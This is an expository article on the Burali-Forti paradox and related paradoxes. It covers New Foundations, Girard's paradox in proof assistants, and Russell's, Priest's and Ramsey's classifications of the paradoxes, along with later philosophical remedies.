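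NF itself is consistent too. The American logician Randall Holmes had claimed a proof since 2010, but it was extremely complicated and early versions contained errors. In 2024 Sky Wilshaw, then a student at Cambridge, verified the difficult part in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw, 2024) states that NF is consistent if ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, is consistent.

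The theorem in Lean is about tangled type theory rather than NF itself. Holmes had shown in 1995 that tangled type theory is consistent exactly if NF is. Wilshaw constructed a model of tangled type theory, a structure in which all its axioms are true. Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine's set theory New Foundations*, reports that the step from this model to NF had not yet been formalised, but it is a standard variant of Jensen's argument. Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC, and Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, mention that one can construct a model of ZFC in it. According to Holmes, the proof does not need the extra strength. The strength of NF is still unknown.

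### Girard's paradox

In type theory every object has a type, and "x : A" means that x is of type A. In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a system with a type of all types, which belonged to itself (Type : Type). Russell's paradox does not carry over directly, because "x : A" cannot be negated within the system. But the argument about ordinals needs only relations and maps between types. Hurkens (1995), in *A simplification of Girard's paradox*, credits Jean-Yves Girard with formalising it in 1972 in a type theory called System U. Girard's argument also proves a falsehood in Martin-Löf's system (nLab, *Burali-Forti's paradox*). A variation on it shows that no program can always decide whether an expression in that system has a given type.

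Thierry Coquand analysed Girard's argument in 1986, and a library for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) contains a version based on that analysis. Alonso (2026) goes through the code in *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant*. This version assumes a type A₀ of codes and an operation i₀ that gives a code to any type with a relation on it. It also assumes that if two relations have the same code, there is an order-preserving map from one to the other. The relations need only be well-founded, meaning they have no infinite descending chains.

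1. Code x is "below" code y if x codes a relation on X, y codes a well-founded relation on Y, and some order-preserving map sends all of X to things that come before a single member of Y.
2. The relation "below" is itself well-founded, so no code is below itself.
3. A₀ is a type and "below" is a relation on it, so together they have a code, Ω.
4. For each code a, let F(a) be the code of all the codes below a, ordered by "below". F(a) is below Ω, because the codes below a are members of A₀ that come before a.
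5. If a is below b, then F(a) is below F(b). So F is an order-preserving map from A₀ to A₀, and everything it yields comes before Ω.
6. By the definition in step 1, Ω is below Ω, which contradicts step 2.

This argument assumes less than the original. It does not require every pair of codes to be comparable, or F(a) to equal a, as premise 4 would suggest. Weakening premises 2 and 4 this far therefore does not block the contradiction, and the fault must lie in assuming A₀ and i₀.

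An obvious candidate for A₀ is the type of all pairs of a type and a relation on it, with i₀ forming the pair. The assumption about equal codes is then easy to prove, but Rocq reports a "Universe Inconsistency" when a user applies the theorem to this candidate. Rocq has an endless series of universes instead of a type of all types. Universes are types whose members are types, and each universe belongs to the next. If the types in the pairs come from universe j, then the type of all the pairs belongs to a higher universe i, so j < i. But step 3 applies i₀ to A₀ itself, which requires j ≥ i, and no choice of i and j meets both requirements.

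The safeguard works only if the software tracks the levels correctly. Debian's *universes-buraliforti-redef.v*, a copy of a Coq test file, contains a variant of the paradox that a beta release of Coq 8.1 accepted because of a bug. Users can also remove the safeguard on purpose. In *Burali-Forti's paradox in MLTT-ish without W-types*, favonia wrote out the paradox in Agda, another proof assistant, using an option that makes the type of types a member of itself.

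### The next universe

The ordinals in a universe U have an order type, but it is an ordinal in the next universe, U⁺. *The Burali-Forti argument in HoTT/UF* (2021), a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation about joint work with Coquand and two others, proves this in a modern type theory. Premise 4 holds because each ordinal α in U is isomorphic to the series of ordinals below it. So, by the original five-step argument, no ordinal in U is isomorphic to the series of all ordinals in U.

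As in Hartogs's theorem, the argument now leads to a useful result, which is that U⁺ contains types with no equivalent in U. With more effort, the four collaborators also found a group (a structure with an operation similar to addition) in U⁺ that is not isomorphic to any group in U.

Premise 1 fails because no single type contains the ordinals of every universe. "All ordinals" means all those of some universe, and the next universe has more. This brings back the repetition from level to level that Quine wanted to remove. Forster (2023) takes the general lesson of the paradox to be that the ordinal of a series of ordinals may differ in type from the ordinals in the series. It seems safe to ignore the difference for countable ordinals, but the paradox shows that one cannot ignore it for all ordinals. NF no longer has levels, but the difference remains as the brackets in T²(α).

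## What kind of paradox it is

ZF blocks Russell's paradox and the Burali-Forti paradox in the same way, by excluding the set that each needs. New Foundations excludes only the set needed for Russell's paradox. The remedies therefore do not settle whether the two paradoxes have the same source.

### Russell's pattern

Russell argued in *On Some Difficulties in the Theory of Transfinite Numbers and Order Types* (1905) that the two paradoxes have the same form. Each involves a property and a rule f. Given any class u whose members all have the property, the rule yields a thing f(u) that also has the property but is not a member of u. Now let W be the class of everything that has the property. Then f(W) has the property, so it is in W, but by the rule it is not in W. So either W or f(W) does not exist.

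| | Burali-Forti paradox | Russell's paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Property | being an ordinal | not being a member of itself |
| f(u) | the first ordinal after all members of u | u itself |
| Why f(u) has the property | it is an ordinal by definition | if u were a member of itself, it would be one of its own members, and none of those is a member of itself |
| Why f(u) is not in u | it comes after every member of u | for the same reason |
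| What may fail to exist | the class of all ordinals, or an ordinal after all of them | only the class |

Russell at first took f(u) to be the ordinal number of u, but this fails for collections with gaps, such as {3, 4, 5}. The rule in the table works for these collections as well.

The last row of the table shows a difference between the paradoxes. In Russell's paradox f(W) is W, so there is only one thing to deny. With the ordinals, one can deny that they form a class, or accept the class and deny that it has an ordinal. Russell knew by then that the ordinals are well-ordered, so he took the second option to mean that "x is a smaller ordinal than y" does not determine a relation, and therefore that there is no series to have a type.

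In New Foundations, Ω exists and is a member of the set of all ordinals, so the theory takes neither option. If f(u) is the ordinal of u, then f(u) does not lie outside u, as required, when u is one of the largest collections, even one without gaps. Russell's reasoning is still valid, but it assumes that the rule works for every class.

Russell also found a copy of the ordinals inside his own paradox. The construction starts with a class that is not a member of itself. Each step applies the rule to the class and adds the result to it, and the steps continue beyond every infinite sequence of them. The resulting series is isomorphic to Ord, and no class in it is a member of itself. Russell credited the proof to G. G. Berry of the Bodleian Library. Starting with the empty class gives ∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}} and so on, which are the sets that von Neumann later used as ordinals. Russell thought that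 whenever a property does not determine a class, the things with that property probably include a series like this. He blamed the contradictions on "self-reproductive" processes, in which any collection of the results yields a further result.

### Three remedies

Russell concluded that the fault lay in logic rather than arithmetic. He considered three changes to logic and did not choose among them.

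The theory of limitation of size holds that a condition determines a class only if not too many things meet it. More exactly, those things must be arrangeable in a series isomorphic to a segment of the ordinals. This rules out both Ord and the class of everything. Russell found the idea plausible at first, but he complained that it leaves unclear how far up the ordinals we may go. Even ω might be too large, in which case every class is finite. The theory's supporters meant to admit every ordinal definable without mentioning the whole series of ordinals, but Russell could not find a precise way to state this.

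The complaint still has some force against ZF. Limitation of size gives a reason to accept Replacement, since assigning one object to each member of a set cannot produce more objects than the set has members. But it doesn't support the claim that an infinite set exists, which ZF adds as a separate axiom.

According to the zigzag theory, the paradoxes come from complicated conditions, not large collections. A simple condition such as "x is not a man" determines a class, however many things meet it. Russell's difficulty was to say which conditions are simple enough. He had found no guide except avoiding contradictions, and he warned that new ones could still arise. Quine's stratification is also a test of a condition's form, and the contradiction in *Mathematical Logic* is the kind Russell feared. Russell added that the theory suited his own paradox better than Burali-Forti's.

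The no-classes theory treats all talk of classes as abbreviation. For example, "the class of φs has one member" becomes "there is something, b, such that a thing is φ exactly when it is b". The theory is safe because it assumes so little, but Russell could not yet use it to prove that there is an uncountable ordinal. He nevertheless wrote in a note added in February 1906 that he had "hardly any doubt" that it solved all the difficulties.

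### The inclosure schema

Russell's pattern covered the contradictions then known in the theory of classes. The philosopher Graham Priest extended it in 1994 to paradoxes about truth and definition. The version in Priest (2010), in *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference*, has two properties, φ and θ, and a rule δ that meet these conditions:

1. *Existence.* There is a set W of all the things that have φ, and W has θ.
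2. For every subset X of W that has θ:
   - *Transcendence.* δ(X) is not in X.
   - *Closure.* δ(X) is in W.

W is a subset of itself, so δ(W) both is and is not in W. For the Burali-Forti paradox, φ is the property of being an ordinal, δ(X) is the first ordinal greater than every member of X, and θ adds no restriction. Priest remarks that the real task is to show that δ(X) exists even when X contains every ordinal.

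The liar paradox comes from the sentence "this sentence is not true". Here φ is "is a true sentence", and θ is "is definable", meaning that some expression names the set. Given a definable set X of true sentences, δ(X) is a sentence s that states that s is not in X. Priest needs θ because s can mention X only if X has a name. If s were in X, it would be true, so it would not be in X. Hence s is not in X, which is what s states, so s is true and belongs to W. When X is W, s amounts to the liar sentence.

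Priest adds a principle of uniform solution, "same kind of paradox, same kind of solution". His own solution is dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. He accepts that there is a totality of all ordinals and that it has contradictory properties. To stop one contradiction from implying every other statement, he has to weaken logic, so he can no longer rely in general on the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B.

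Priest's schema resembles Russell's pattern, but Russell concludes that W or f(W) does not exist, whereas Priest makes the existence of W one of the conditions. *Russell's Schema, Not Priest's Inclosure* (2009) argues that Russell's theorem is not Priest's schema and questions whether the schema fits the paradoxes of definability.

### Ramsey's division

In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey divided the paradoxes into two groups. He put Burali-Forti's with Russell's, because both use only logical and mathematical notions such as class and number. He put the liar paradox with the paradoxes of definability, because they also involve language or thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Peano had already distinguished two kinds of paradox in 1906.

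In 1905 the Hungarian mathematician Julius König published a paradox that belongs with Burali-Forti's by form, although Ramsey's criterion separates the two. *The Paradoxes of Self-Negation* (Janzen, 2017) fits to the schema a version about the ordinals that some phrase defines. There are only countably many phrases, so some ordinals have no definition, and one of these is the smallest. But "the smallest ordinal without a definition" defines it. The rule δ is almost the same as in the Burali-Forti paradox, since it picks the first ordinal not in X.

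The usual remedy for the Burali-Forti paradox, denying that all ordinals form a set, does not resolve König's paradox, because the ordinals with definitions are few enough to form a set. One has to restrict the notion of definition instead. Priest would regard this difference as the lack of uniformity he objects to, but it seems a good reason to keep Ramsey's division, since two arguments can have the same outline and go wrong at different steps.

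Janzen classifies the paradoxes differently, by whether they yield a statement equivalent to its own negation. The liar and Russell's paradox both yield one. In Russell's case, R is a member of R exactly if it is not. The Burali-Forti argument yields no such statement, so Janzen groups it with König's paradox.

Critics have also questioned whether the schema fits the right arguments. *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013) points out that Cantor's proof that the real numbers are uncountable fits it, although that proof is an ordinary reductio. The schema also leaves out Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence such as "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" to prove that Santa Claus exists, by reasoning much like that of the liar paradox. According to Janzen, Priest replies that a genuine inclosure needs true premises, and that most versions of Curry's paradox belong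 to another family because they do not involve negation. The reply about premises helps little with the Burali-Forti paradox, where the dispute is about whether premise 1 is true.

In 2008 Emil Badici objected more specifically that Existence cannot be the source of the liar. Russell's paradox disappears if the class W does not exist, but the liar needs only the word "true", not a set of all true sentences. Priest replied that to be true is to be one of the totality of true things, and that quantifying over things presupposes a totality of them. Janzen explains that Badici doubts this for vague words, which have no sharply bounded totality. Users of ZF also deny Priest's assumption about quantifying, since they routinely make statements about all ordinals without accepting a set of all ordinals.

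Haixia Zhong proposed another criterion for separating the set-theoretic paradoxes from the semantic ones. Priest's reply, *Definition Inclosed* (2012), argues that this criterion divides them in the wrong place.

Priest has since applied the schema to the sorites paradox, in which tiny steps lead from a red patch to a blue one. He accepts the liar argument as sound but rejects the sorites argument as invalid, since otherwise one could prove that red things are blue. So even for Priest, a shared form does not settle which step of an argument to reject.

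### In what sense the argument is self-referential

The Burali-Forti paradox is circular because of how it defines Ω, not because anything in it mentions itself, as the liar sentence does. Ω is the ordinal of the series of all ordinals, and that series is supposed to contain Ω. Logicians call such a definition impredicative, because it refers to a totality that contains the thing defined. Janzen finds this kind of circularity in every paradox that Priest treats.

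The circle is easier to see in hypergame, a paradox that William Zwicker published in 1987 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008). Call a game well-founded if every play of it ends after finitely many moves. In hypergame, the first player names a well-founded game and the two then play it. Any play lasts one move longer than a play of some well-founded game, so hypergame is well-founded too. But then the first player can name hypergame, the second can name it again, and they can go on like this forever. Hypergame can outlast any well-founded game by one move and would also be a well-founded game, much as Ω would be larger than every ordinal and also be an ordinal.

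Impredicative definitions are not faulty in themselves. "The tallest person in the room" defines someone by reference to a group that includes that person, and it works because the people are there whether or not we describe them. With Ω, the existence of the totality is in doubt. In 1905 the French mathematician Jules Richard proposed that a thing may never be defined using a collection that contains it, and Poincaré and Russell took up the idea. This rules out Ω, but it also rules out many definitions in ordinary mathematics, such as that of the smallest number greater than or equal to every member of a set.

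### The paradox without sets

Florio and Leach-Krouse think set theory has dealt with only part of the problem. In their view, ZF's theorem that the ordinals do not form a set is unproblematic, but ZF leaves open a question about the ordinals themselves, which they take to be a question about abstraction.

An abstraction principle introduces objects by stating when two of them are identical. Frege's example was direction: line a has the same direction as line b exactly if the lines are parallel. Ordinal abstraction has the same shape. For any well-orderings R and S,

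ord(R) = ord(S) ↔ R ≅ S

where ≅ means "is isomorphic to". R and S are relations here, and the principle does not mention sets. A similar principle for cardinal numbers, that the number of Fs is the number of Gs exactly if one can pair them one to one, is consistent. Ordinal abstraction leads to a contradiction, given five assumptions:

1. Comprehension holds for relations, so every condition on two things determines a relation between them.
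2. Every well-ordering has an ordinal.
3. One can quantify over all ordinals.
4. One can quantify over all relations.
5. Ordinals are objects, so a relation can order them as it orders people or numbers.

By comprehension, the condition "α is a smaller ordinal than β" determines a relation, which well-orders all the ordinals. Ordinal abstraction covers this relation, so the relation has an ordinal, Ω. Since Ω is an object and an ordinal, it has a place in the series of ordinals, and the contradiction follows as before. Each solution drops one of the assumptions.

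If comprehension covers only conditions that do not quantify over relations, nothing guarantees that the relation "smaller" between ordinals exists. One ordinal is smaller than another if some well-ordering of the first type matches a segment of some well-ordering of the second, and this condition quantifies over relations. The result is close to Russell's option of a class of ordinals without a series. But the restriction also blocks the usual proof that any two well-orderings are comparable, the claim Burali-Forti set out to refute, because that proof depends on a condition of the same kind.

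Cantor gave up the assumption that every well-ordering has an ordinal, and so do the class theories. The drawback is that some well-orderings then have no ordinal, and it is hard to explain why, except that giving them one leads to a contradiction. Calling them too long does not help, since "too long" here means only "at least as long as Ord".

**Quantifying over all ordinals.** The philosopher Geoffrey Hellman thinks we must choose between having an ordinal for every well-ordering and speaking of absolutely all ordinals, and he gives up speaking of them all. Michael Dummett had called concepts such as that of an ordinal indefinitely extensible. Given any definite totality of ordinals, we can conceive of an ordinal greater than all of them, and so of a larger totality. Dummett at first considered this a kind of vagueness. He later preferred to think of the concept as having an increasing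 sequence of extensions, in which "what is hazy is the length of the sequence". Priest accepts that the ordinals are indefinitely extensible but denies that they therefore lack a totality.

This way out is hard to state, because someone who says that no quantifier ranges over all ordinals seems to have just quantified over all ordinals. Hellman's view also leads to a denial of absolute generality, the possibility of speaking about everything whatever, since anyone who can speak about everything can speak about every ordinal by adding "that is an ordinal". Ferrier quotes the philosopher David Lewis's charge that whoever denies absolute generality "violates his own stricture in the very act of proclaiming it!"

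Ferrier still defends the denial and uses a distinction between "any" and "every" to argue that it can be expressed. One can assert of any ordinal that there is a larger one without claiming to survey every ordinal. He blames unrestricted quantification for the set-theoretic paradoxes and for versions of them in semantics and the logic of plurals. Rejecting it would be a uniform solution without true contradictions, so even if Priest is right that the paradoxes call for one solution, that solution need not be dialetheism.

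Stewart Shapiro has explored restricting the relations we quantify over instead. On this view, the relation "smaller" exists, but it lies outside the range of relations we used to define the ordinals. We can widen the range to include it, but then another relation lies outside the wider range. This explains why the relation was missing, which merely restricting comprehension does not. But Lewis's charge applies again, this time to relations, because "no range includes all relations" is itself a statement about all relations.

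Florio and Leach-Krouse reject the assumption that ordinals are objects, which they say the literature had never questioned. Following Russell's no-classes theory, they treat talk of ordinals as a convenient way to state truths of higher-order logic, which quantifies over relations as well as objects. "The ordinal of R is smaller than the ordinal of S" then means only that R is isomorphic to a proper initial segment of S. On this view, ordinals are not objects, so no relation between objects can put them in order. The ordering of the ordinals belongs to a higher level, and so does its length.

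They argue that this theory agrees with the standard intuitions about ordinals. It also treats the Burali-Forti paradox the way the no-classes theory treats Russell's, by denying that expressions that look like names stand for objects. This supports grouping the two paradoxes together, as Russell and Ramsey both did, but it does not require including the liar paradox.

The drawback is that ordinals again come in levels, as they do in type theory, and a number such as 3 reappears at each one. Which ordinals exist at the lowest level also depends on how many objects there are. If there were only finitely many objects, no well-ordering of them would have type ω. Florio and Leach-Krouse present their theory as a contribution to the project of reducing mathematics to higher-order logic, but it is doubtful that logic alone can guarantee infinitely many objects.
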